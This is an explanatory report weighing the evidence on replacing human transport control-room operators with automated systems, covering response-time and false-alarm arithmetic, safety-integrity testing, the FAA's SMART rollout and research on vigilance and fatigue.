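# Replacing human control-room operators with automated systems in transport: the evidence on speed, attention and fatigue

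## What control-room operators do and why machines are proposed instead

Control-room operators watch over a transport system from a central room or tower and intervene when something dangerous happens. They include railway signallers, train dispatchers, metro controllers, air traffic controllers, motorway traffic operators and people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely. Much of their work is now supervisory control, in which a machine does the routine task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Some manufacturers, researchers and transport companies want machines to take over more of the monitoring too. They argue that automated systems react faster than people and never lose attention or tire.

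### The work in three control rooms

Badrock, a signaller on the line between Hastings and London Charing Cross, described her job in *What's it like to be a signaller?* (2023), from Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure. Her shift starts with a handover from a colleague, who tells her where the trains are and what equipment has failed. As each train moves, it trips electrical circuits in the track, which light up lamps in her signal box. Before the train arrives, she sets the route, lowers the barriers at any level crossing, checks that the crossing is clear and then pulls the lever for the signal. She watches four crossings by closed-circuit television and also manages another that local residents ask her permission to use, a single-line tunnel and two sidings. She also has to keep trains away from colleagues repairing the track.

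Her lever-operated box is one of the more traditional places a signaller can work. Network Rail's recruitment page, *Signallers*, describes higher-grade jobs in computerised centres, where one person handles many trains over a much larger area. Lower-grade signallers often work alone. Signallers in both kinds of job may have to deal with trespassers on the line or a driver reporting a fault.

An airport tower controller works from screens, which show each plane's position, altitude and speed, and by looking out of the window. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, controllers scan the runways by eye, for instance to check that a plane's tail has cleared the tarmac. Freethink's *Aerospace engineer explains why AI can’t replace air traffic controllers* describes a less routine case. The pilot of a small aircraft radios that the cockpit indicators can't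 confirm the landing gear is down. The controller has the pilot fly low past the tower, looks at the gear, reports that it seems to be down, and calls out the fire trucks anyway.

The equivalent operators for English motorways work in seven regional centres, which National Highways, the government's road company, staffs around the clock. National Highways' *Customer service operations* lists their duties, which include monitoring traffic, setting signals, taking calls from the public, talking to the emergency and vehicle recovery services, and sending out traffic officers. A KentOnline reporter who visited a control centre watched the team stop traffic, find contractors and get a pothole filled within half an hour of the first call.

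The arguments about speed, attention and fatigue concern watching and reacting, but much of an operator's job is other work, such as calling a contractor to repair a pothole. Even if a machine spotted stopped cars better than every operator, someone would still have to do that work.

### From hazard to protection

A response chain is the series of steps between the start of a hazard and the moment people are safe from it. The steps are detect, notice, verify, decide and act. Suppose a car breaks down in a live motorway lane. A radar unit detects it, or a passing driver sees it and phones. The operator notices the alert or the call, uses a camera to verify whether a car is there, decides which lanes to close and whom to send, and then acts by setting the signs and dispatching a patrol. If the steps happen one after another, the total delay is the sum of the time each one takes.

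Road authorities already divide the work in roughly this way. In *Highway Network Operations*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), electronic detectors raise an automatic alert for a "potential" incident, and operators use cameras to verify it before they dispatch anyone. *Response Current Practices* (James, Sharpe and Cornwell, 2021) studied how road authorities in Austria, England, Scotland and the Netherlands deal with stopped vehicles. It found that without automatic detection, reports reach the operator through a complicated mix of contact methods and procedures, which causes delay. But when Badrock looks at a crossing and sees a pedestrian on it, she detects, notices and verifies the hazard in one glance.

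Three measures describe how well a person or a machine does the detecting:

- **Detection rate** is the share of real hazards that the person or system reports.
- **False discovery rate** is the share of alerts that correspond to no real hazard.
- **Time to detect** runs from the start of the hazard to the alert.

An invented example shows how the first two differ. Suppose 100 cars stop in live lanes in a month, and a radar system sends 150 alerts. Of these, 90 are for 90 different stopped cars and 60 are false. The detection rate is 90/100, or 90%. The false discovery rate is 60/150, or 40%, so operators should expect to find no stopped car for four in ten alerts.

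Time to detect needs more care than it usually gets, because it ends at the alert and leaves out everything the operator does afterwards. It also covers only the hazards the system detects, so a system that misses the difficult cases altogether can have a better average than one that detects them late, even though the second is more useful.

The measures also conflict with each other. Engineers can usually raise a detection rate by making the detector more sensitive, but this produces more false alerts. James and colleagues report that operators who get too many false alerts come to distrust the technology and disengage from it. The detector then finds more hazards, but the operator takes longer to notice them.

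### What "replacement" can mean

Replacing operators can mean any of four arrangements, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

The most modest proposal is for the machine to detect problems and a person to decide what to do. Motorway radar works this way, as does Aimee, a system that NATS, Britain's air navigation provider, has been testing at Heathrow. Cameras cover the whole airfield, software flags possible conflicts between aircraft, and the controller decides how to respond.

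A machine can go further and recommend a course of action. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using such software, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), in September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data on weather, schedules and traffic to predict congestion. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), a team near Washington sends SMART's suggestions to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers around the country for consideration.

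In other systems, the machine acts and a person can override it. *Safe and driverless public transport*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes two underground lines in Nuremberg that have run without drivers since 2008. If someone falls onto the track, sensors detect the obstacle and the train brakes. Staff in the control centre monitor operations and can intervene. National Highways' *Meet Mateo Garcia* describes a similar arrangement for roads through an imagined operator's day. An automated alert tells Mateo of an incident. He looks at it on camera and confirms that the system has already set the signals and is diverting traffic.

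In the most radical arrangement, no person supervises at all. Driverless metros still have human supervisors, although people often cite them as examples of this arrangement. Unattended train operation, which means running trains with no staff required on board, removes the driver but keeps the control centre. The train manufacturer Alstom states in *Who drives the driverless train?* that a human operator is always in the control centre and can take over if a train malfunctions and speak to passengers over the intercom. Some of the driver's duties have therefore moved to the control room. A good safety record on a driverless line is evidence about driverless trains that people supervise. Removing those supervisors would be a separate step that needs its own evidence.

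The arrangements are also less distinct in practice than on paper. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it has handed over the decision, even if the job description still assigns it to the operator. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for reduced checking of a system that usually works. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor, told Scientific American that once people depend on automation, "you lower your guard".

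### The speed argument

Fraunhofer says that "monitoring systems react faster than humans to unforeseen events," but gives no measurement. The claim is easy to believe for the Nuremberg trains, because a sensor triggers the brakes without a person having to notice the problem, verify it and decide what to do. It is much less obvious for a system that puts an alert on somebody's screen, since that person still has to do most of those steps.

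Alstom also writes of newer on-board systems that make decisions more quickly than humans. The benefit it describes is a faster turnaround at the end of the line, which lets the operator run more trains but has little to do with hazards.

The opposite claim is also made about air traffic control. *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (Higgins, 2025) presents the view that the work is so complex that AI can't react quickly enough to handle it.

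Only a timed comparison on the same hazards, measured from the start of each hazard to the moment when traffic is protected, can settle the speed argument. The result would support the argument if the automated arrangement were quicker without missing more hazards or stopping much more traffic unnecessarily. Fast detection alone would not be enough. The argument fails for a system if someone then takes two minutes to look at the alert, or if the operator spends the time saved checking whether it is real.

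### The attention argument

Human controllers have to look from one plane to another, while Aimee's cameras cover every direction at once and its software can follow many aircraft continuously. Andy Taylor of NATS, a former controller, told Scientific American that engineers can train the system to look for exactly what a controller looks for. On the roads, James and colleagues expected that as detection technology advances, the human interface is "likely to become the most inconsistent component in the system". Network Rail lists attention management among the skills it wants in a signaller.

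In the study by James and colleagues, however, interviews suggested that an organisation's procedures have the greatest influence on how a control room performs, partly because procedures limit the damage one person's lapse can do. If that's right, comparing a machine with a lone human observer exaggerates what the machine would add to a well-run room.

The attention argument holds only if operators detect fewer hazards, or react more slowly, the longer they watch (psychologists call this the vigilance decrement), and the machine's detection rate stays steady and at least as high as theirs. A camera that records continuously may still be poor at detecting hazards if it can't make out a dark car in fog. The argument would also be weaker if operators relaxed so much when working with the machine that the pair missed hazards the person alone would have caught.

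### The fatigue argument

Fatigue is reduced alertness caused by sleep loss, time of day or long working hours. It differs from the decline in attention during a single watch, since an operator can be exhausted at the start of a shift or bored despite being well rested. Signallers work nights, evenings, weekends and bank holidays, and Network Rail requires them to live within a 50-minute commute of their workplace to help manage fatigue.

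The argument for automation rests mostly on conditions in American air traffic control. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and many of those it has work mandatory overtime, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The Week's *How AI can — and cannot — be used to help air traffic controllers* cites a New York Times investigation that found controllers often fall asleep on the job.

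Automation's supporters would have evidence for their case if operators missed more hazards or reacted more slowly at night and after overtime, while a machine doing the same task performed as well at four in the morning as during the day. The comparison should also include the hours when a system has failed or is down for repair, particularly because the person who then has to take over may be the same tired operator. Even if fatigue is as serious as the evidence suggests, that supports hiring more controllers and writing better rosters at least as directly as it supports automation. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller quoted by WWNO, called SMART another tool in the toolbox and doubted that it would do much about the staffing shortage.

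### The official American position

The US Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, accepts that controllers make mistakes and concludes that they need better tools. In an April 2026 interview for CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, he asked himself whether he would have AI manage the airspace instead of a controller and answered "hell no". AVweb reported that he told a dinner audience in September that AI would be "a slow roll into the airspace", at first giving controllers information such as routes around bad weather. When SMART went into use around Washington on 21 September, he promised that "humans control the airspace, humans make decisions", according to Common Dreams' *FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs*.

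SMART's design fits that promise so far. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built the software under an $875 million contract, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that its users are traffic managers, who plan flows across the whole airspace, rather than controllers, who keep individual aircraft apart. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a planning layer and leaves responsibility for separation with controllers.

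Critics argue for keeping people in charge mainly because of unfamiliar emergencies, such as the one in the landing-gear story. According to Scientific American, AI lacks the adaptability to handle events unlike those in past flight data. This prediction needs testing as much as the supporters' claims do. Records of operators regularly rescuing situations outside a machine's design would support it, while evidence that such rescues are very rare, or that machines handle the same situations equally well, would weaken it.

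The rollout has since gone faster than planned, while the policy on who decides has not changed. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART from the Washington area to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Two dozen House Democrats complained in a letter that this was 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. Representative Rick Larsen was not reassured, and said aviation unions were telling him the opposite.

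The FAA's published results from the Washington trial are about efficiency. ABC News reports that 180 flights were rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel on each. These results don't show whether a machine would spot a hazard sooner than a controller, or more reliably at the end of a night shift. Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, and Bedford named none.

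## Calculations of response time, false alarms and proof of safety

Before trying an automated system on a live railway or road, engineers can use simple arithmetic to calculate how far a train travels while someone reacts, what share of alerts will be false, how much a second safeguard helps and how long a test must run to prove the system safe. The results are only as accurate as the inputs, which are assumptions unless a source is given.

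### Stopping a train

A train travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) and braking at a steady 1 m/s² has a braking distance of about 247 m, which is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, assumed the same deceleration for emergency braking, but noted that a realistic model would need to include factors such as adhesion and the mix of brakes on the train.

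Each second of delay before the brakes come on adds about 22 m to the stopping distance. The train needs 258 m to stop with a delay of 0.5 seconds and 358 m with a delay of 5 seconds. If a car is stalled on the track 300 m ahead, the train stops 42 m short of it with the shorter delay and hits it at about 39 km/h with the longer one. Under a German standard that Tagiew cites, engineers assume that the car's driver will die if the train hits it at 40 km/h.

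Reaction times matter much less if the hazard comes into view too late. Tagiew collected measurements of how far away train drivers spot objects. The median distance for a person on the track was 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. A train at 80 km/h can't stop within 240 m even with no delay. From 60 m, a system that reacts in half a second only slows the train to about 72 km/h before it hits the person. To stop in time, the train would have to be running at less than 38 km/h. A sensor with a longer range would help more here than a faster reaction, and so would a fixed detector at a level crossing, which can find an obstacle while the train is still far away.

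Faster detection shortens the whole response by a much smaller proportion if someone must still verify the report and act on it. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to detect a hazard, and that noticing the report, verifying it, deciding and acting take another 30 seconds, including 15 for the camera check. A machine that detects the hazard in 1 second is ten times faster, but it cuts the total by less than a quarter, from 40 seconds to 31. An unbraked train still covers almost 700 m in 31 seconds. Shortening the camera check from 15 seconds to 5 would save slightly more time than the machine does.

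If the machine applied the brakes itself, it would remove nearly all of those 30 seconds, but nobody would check whether the hazard was real before the train stopped.

### False alarms when hazards are rare

Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

real share = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of checks in which a hazard is present, d is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of safe checks that set off an alert. The false discovery rate is instead the share of alerts that are false.

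If a hazard is present in 1 of every 100,000 checks, and the system detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe checks, the formula gives about 1% as the share of alarms that are real. Ten million checks would include 100 hazards, of which the system would report 99. The other 9,999,900 checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The system would therefore give the right answer in 99.9% of checks but have a false discovery rate of about 99%.

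Better detection barely changes this, since perfect detection would add one real alert to the 99. To make half the alerts real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate about a hundredfold. Tagiew makes the same point about trains, where false alarms have to be much rarer than misses because the track is almost always clear. On many mainline trains, a false alarm that triggers the emergency brake also holds up traffic and can damage the train, because nobody can release the brake until the train has stopped.

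Suppose a stricter setting lowers the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 0.001%. Over the same ten million checks, the two settings would produce the following numbers of false alarms and misses.

| Setting | Hazards found | Hazards missed | False alarms | Real share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Strict | 90 | 10 | about 100 | 47% |

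The sensitive setting finds nine more hazards and produces 9,900 more false alarms, or 1,100 for each extra hazard. If alerts trigger the brakes automatically, each extra hazard found comes with 1,100 needless emergency stops. If alerts go to an operator, each false alarm requires only a look at a camera. But if operators get so used to false alarms that they dismiss one in ten real alerts, they respond to about 89 hazards, fewer than the 90 they would respond to under the strict setting if they acted on every real alert. The right setting therefore depends on how people respond to alerts as well as on the detector's performance.

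Tagiew proposes that developers chart the trade-off between detection range and false alarms. One axis shows the distance at which a system detects a given share of obstacles, and the other shows its false alarms per hour. Range alone is not enough to judge a system, because one that permanently signals an obstacle would have an excellent range but be useless.

These counts treat every check as independent, but checks of successive frames from a real camera aren't. If software mistakes a shadow for a person, it will probably do so in every frame until the shadow moves, so the operator may get one long alarm instead of hundreds of short ones. Any quoted false alarm rate therefore needs a definition of what counts as one check.

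### Adding a second safeguard

If one safeguard misses 10% of hazards, adding a second, independent safeguard that also misses 10% reduces the share missed to 10% of 10%, or 1%.

If a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog that blinds both, then both miss the same 1% of all hazards. Each also misses another 9% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide in 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, of cases. Together they miss about 1.8%, nearly double the rate if their misses were independent. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several safeguards at once. A third safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce the figure to about 1.1%, because all three would still miss the 1% due to the shared cause.

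The calculation also assumes that either safeguard can stop the train alone. An operator who looks at a camera only after an alert can't catch hazards the machine has missed. The operator can reject false alarms, but may also reject real ones. If the machine reports 90% of hazards and the operator correctly confirms 90% of those alerts, the system responds to 81% of hazards, compared with 90% if the machine acted alone.

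Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, multiplied miss rates in this way for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. Each module in their design has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.16%. The train carries three such modules and brakes if they disagree. Assuming that an obstacle or a degraded camera image occurs twice a day, they calculated about 3.4 dangerous misses per 10 billion hours. This is about 300 times lower than the limit they adopted, one per 10 million hours.

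That margin depends almost entirely on the three modules failing independently. If one in a thousand of a module's misses had a cause that also made the other two miss, the train would have about 1.3 dangerous misses per 10 million hours, too many to meet the safety target. To deal with shared causes, Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect when fog or snow has ruined the picture, in which case the train stops. They also propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module rely on the same pixels. It isn't clear that such a test could rule out a dependence as small as one in a thousand. The European rail standard EN 50129 allows engineers to count redundancy only against random hardware faults, so they would need a different standard to certify the neural network. The design also causes more needless stops, because any of the six channels can halt the train. If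 each channel had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate for the train could reach 0.6%.

There is experimental evidence against assuming that versions of ordinary software fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. The paper also explains why a test that finds no joint failures can mislead. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together roughly once per 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once per 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and most likely never see a joint failure.

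Extra checks can worsen results. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulated a train whose software recognised trackside signals, with two added safeguards, one of which accepted a signal only where a map showed one. Both safeguards dealt effectively with false detections of stop signals, but using them together gave worse results than using the map check alone.

### Proving that failures are rare

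If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T = 3.0/λ, or about 3 million hours. One system running day and night would take 342 years. A hundred identical systems would take about three and a half years, provided none of them failed dangerously. A single dangerous failure during the trial would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

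Rail engineers set such targets using safety integrity levels (SILs), four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limits here come from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, who work for Alstom. The test hours match those in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

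| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than one per | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 |

On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking, which stops signallers or computers from setting conflicting routes, is a SIL 4 function, and train door control is SIL 3.

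Many hours of operation aren't enough to prove that a system is safe. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the statistics work only if the system's future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as its past ones, and if someone has noticed every failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that some software didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. The condition about inputs is especially hard to meet for AI, because weather, clothing and vehicles vary. If engineers retrain the network after an incident, they also change the system they were testing, so strictly they should start counting the hours again from zero.

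According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, railways currently use AI only for work that isn't safety-critical, and the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for falls short of SIL requirements. The conclusion may well be right, but accuracy is measured per decision and a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour, so whether a detector meets a SIL also depends on how often hazards appear. On a line where an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles would miss one per million hours, which is on the edge of SIL 2. On a line with two obstacles a day, the same detector would miss one every 1,200 hours.

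Tagiew explains that European rail approval also allows developers to compare a system with a human driver, if they have data on how well drivers perform. This is easier than the 342-year test, which no human operator could pass either. Developers can then measure miss rates per hazard. If a machine detects 300 staged hazards in a row, the result shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of hazards of that kind. A team could do this in weeks, though it would learn little about rare software faults or about hazards nobody thought to stage.

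### Justifying an AI-driven train

Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024), in *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, take SIL 2 as the usual requirement for such systems and reject testing alone as a way to prove it. They say 90% confidence would require 3 million to 30 million hours of testing. Their multiplier of 3 is the usual one for 95% confidence. The multiplier for 90% is 2.3, which gives 2.3 million to 23 million hours, still too long for testing alone to be practical.

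Shubinsky and colleagues also see problems with expert judgement and simulation. Few experts know these systems well enough to judge them. Engineers who build a simulation must show that it matches the real system, and must redo the work whenever the algorithms change. Shubinsky and colleagues therefore want to rely more on records of how the manufacturer managed quality and prevented errors during design, which they combine with a mathematical model of how the system fails.

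The model is a graph of the states a system can be in. For a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a yard, everything works in one state. In others, the cameras, the control system or a separate safety device has failed, alone or in combination. Engineers estimate how often the locomotive moves from one state to another, using expert judgement where they have no data. They then calculate the average time to reach a dangerous state, find the factors that most affect the result, and improve the design or the model. In this example, extra monitoring raised the control system from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 to SIL 3 for more than a quarter of its mean time to failure. Repairing faults in an hour instead of a week cut the calculated danger almost thirtyfold.

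These results come from a model that assumes the monitoring catches nearly every failure of the control system and the cameras. This is plausible for a dead camera, but a neural network that fails to recognise a person gives no sign that anything is wrong. Shubinsky and colleagues propose two checks that would help: comparing what the onboard and trackside cameras detect, and testing whether the train recognises signals and masts at known positions as it passes them. The second would show that the network can still recognise a mast, which is weaker evidence that it can recognise someone lying on the track. They acknowledge that it is very hard to predict the system's safety numerically without operating data.

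Experience with prototypes persuaded the designers that automatic train operation can't yet be fully trusted to protect trains alone, so they keep an operator. The onboard system raises alarms readily, and an operator in a control centre, who watches over several locomotives, looks at the video and cancels false alarms by radio. The designers note that a train would otherwise stop for a plastic bag.

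This division of work deals with the problem of delay. If the train brakes before the operator has looked, a slow response delays the train but doesn't make it less safe. The danger is then that the operator will cancel a real alarm by mistake. At the rates assumed earlier for rare hazards, the operator would cancel about 100 false alarms for every real one, and so would be poorly prepared to recognise the real one. Shubinsky and colleagues call the operator's reaction a critical component, and it depends on a steady camera image and a good broadband connection. Fog that causes errors in the onboard software would also obscure the operator's picture.

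Another option is to pair the AI with a simpler system. According to Shubinsky and colleagues, Braband and Schäbe's *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) requires an additional device whose structure never changes, so that engineers can prove its safety by conventional methods. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies a similar idea to autonomous vehicles. A laser-based detector, whose limits engineers can derive mathematically, triggers braking if the AI misses a critical obstacle. The guarantee holds only below a calculated maximum speed and assumes that no sensor fails. One part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives examples of how to apply the specification, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

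### What automation leaves for people

If an operator has to stay, the kind of job left to them matters. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators then take control only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. But skills and knowledge fade without use. Operators who haven't been running a process also lack a feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that feel. She worried that automated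 plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. The most successful automated systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

She still wanted automation for failures that develop within seconds, where she called for a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. The braking example supports her, since it can be too late to save a train before an operator has finished looking at the screen.

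Her paper's evidence that skills fade is weaker than the argument's reputation might suggest. She cites studies in which experienced operators changed a process smoothly while inexperienced ones overshot the target. These studies compare different people, so they don't show that a person's skill declines after years of monitoring. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies persisted. It relied on case studies, which can show that a problem exists but not how often it outweighs the benefits. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes the argument further by treating variability in human performance as an asset without which procedures and automation would rarely work.

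Automation can make a system safer overall even if Bainbridge is right that it erodes operators' skill. Suppose a control room deals with 100 disturbances a year, 99 easy and one hard. Practised operators who mishandle 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones make about 1.2 mistakes a year. If a machine handles all the easy ones perfectly, and the operators get so out of practice that they mishandle half of the hard ones, the total falls to 0.5 mistakes a year, although each hard disturbance is two and a half times as likely to be mishandled.

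Automation would have made matters worse if the practised operators had mishandled only 0.1% of easy disturbances, because they would have made only about 0.3 mistakes a year. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.3% on easy disturbances. If Bainbridge's remedies, a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or regular practice on a simulator, kept the error rate on hard disturbances at 20%, automation would reduce mistakes however rarely operators mishandled the easy ones.

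## Experiments and workplace studies of human attention and fatigue

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watching for rare events, mostly with volunteers doing artificial tasks and occasionally with working operators. Many of these experiments found that people detect fewer events the longer they watch. Others found that operators miss many events from the first minute, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

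### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and that he published his first results in 1948.

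Mackworth's volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps, about one a second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened about 12 times in each half-hour. According to PsyToolkit, a website that hosts psychological tests, double steps made up just over half a percent of all movements.

The volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

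The size of the fall in detections varies. A historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two. People also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect. A 1966 review of the early experiments concluded that slower reactions and missed signals were two signs of the same change.

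### Three ways to miss a signal

A watcher who misses a double step may not have seen it, may have seen something but not felt sure enough to report it, or may have been thinking about something else. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish the first two. Gawron (2019) explains the theory in *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE.

Signal detection theory treats detection as a decision based on noisy evidence. Even when there is no signal, the strength of the evidence varies from moment to moment, and a plot of how often each strength occurs forms a bell curve. When there is a signal, the evidence is stronger on average and forms a second bell curve further along the scale. The curves overlap, so evidence of middling strength could come from a signal or from noise alone. The observer picks a cutoff and reports a signal when the evidence is above it.

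Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the observer's cutoff for reporting a signal. It is usually measured by β, the likelihood of the evidence at the cutoff when a signal is present, divided by its likelihood when no signal is present. An observer with a high β is cautious and raises fewer false alarms but misses more signals.

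If an observer starts with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff halfway between the peaks, each of the three changes in the table would cut detections to about half.

| What changes | Signals detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of watch) | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1, cutoff stays put | 50% | 16% |
| Cutoff rises by one standard deviation | 50% | 2% |
| Observer ignores the task 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

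Researchers need to count false alarms as well as missed signals to tell these observers apart, but many vigilance experiments produce too few false alarms to make the distinction.

These problems have different remedies. A clearer display would help an observer who can no longer distinguish signals from background. An observer who hesitates to report possible signals may only need a manager to say that false alarms are welcome. Continuous automated monitoring is most obviously a remedy for lapses in attention.

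Caution can also be correct. Gawron gives the formula for the best cutoff:

best β = (P(no signal) / P(signal)) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a detection + cost of a miss)

If a signal is present in 1% of checks and both kinds of error matter equally, as do both kinds of correct answer, the best β is 99. This means the observer should report a signal only when the evidence is 99 times likelier with a signal than without one. If detecting a signal and avoiding a miss matter 99 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the best β falls to 1. Operators who rarely see a real hazard and get complaints whenever they stop a train unnecessarily have good reason to become more reluctant to report hazards, even if that's the wrong policy for the railway.

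### The dispute over what declines

Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about whether observers' sensitivity to signals falls over time. Broadbent and Gregory found that sensitivity stayed the same while observers grew more cautious. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* notes that observers in the first study did not detect fewer signals as time went on, so there was no decline in detections for caution to explain.

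Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that whether people become less sensitive to signals over time depends on the task. His volunteers listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to pick out a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell only in the loudness task at the faster rate. In all four conditions, volunteers became more cautious about reporting a signal.

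In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that the loss of sensitivity was far more widespread. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The average fall was 0.73 on a standardised scale, on which psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

That result is less secure than it looks because false alarms are rare. If observers raise almost none at the start, the rate can't fall much further when they become more cautious. They lose detections without a matching drop in false alarms, which counts as a loss of sensitivity under the usual formulas. Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation in 2016 by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words. For one group, they added the names of creatures without four legs as lures to provoke more false alarms. When they analysed only the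 responses to the targets and lures, caution still increased but sensitivity no longer fell. In a large 2021 dataset, sensitivity also declined only among participants who had hardly any false alarms at the start.

McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals to identify lapses of attention, because a person who isn't paying attention misses strong signals as well as weak ones. They found evidence of reduced sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to the 2021 dataset, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes usually operate together and that sensitivity may still fall in some tasks. That seems right, although the studies best able to separate the causes support caution and lapses more than a steady loss of sensitivity.

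In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley analysed results from a task closer to reading instruments, in which 180 people played the role of cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared. The numbers averaged 490 during normal activity and 510 during an attack, but varied enough that no single number was sufficient to tell the two apart. Attacks made up 20% of the displays, and the task lasted 12 minutes.

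Gyles and colleagues compared the first four minutes with the last four, using a model in which a person either judges the numbers or has lapsed and is guessing. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess that there was an attack when they lapsed. But when they were paying attention, they got slightly better at judging the numbers, perhaps through practice. Overall, the detection rate fell by about one percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from no change. Reaction times changed by no more than a few milliseconds.

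The decrement is not always small. Gyles and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment, also using numbers, in which detections dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Signals made up 2% of displays or fewer, which is closer to the rate in a control room than 20% is. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the rarity of signals may not fully explain the larger drop. Performance in the 12-minute watch was stable but not good, since participants missed roughly a quarter of the attacks throughout.

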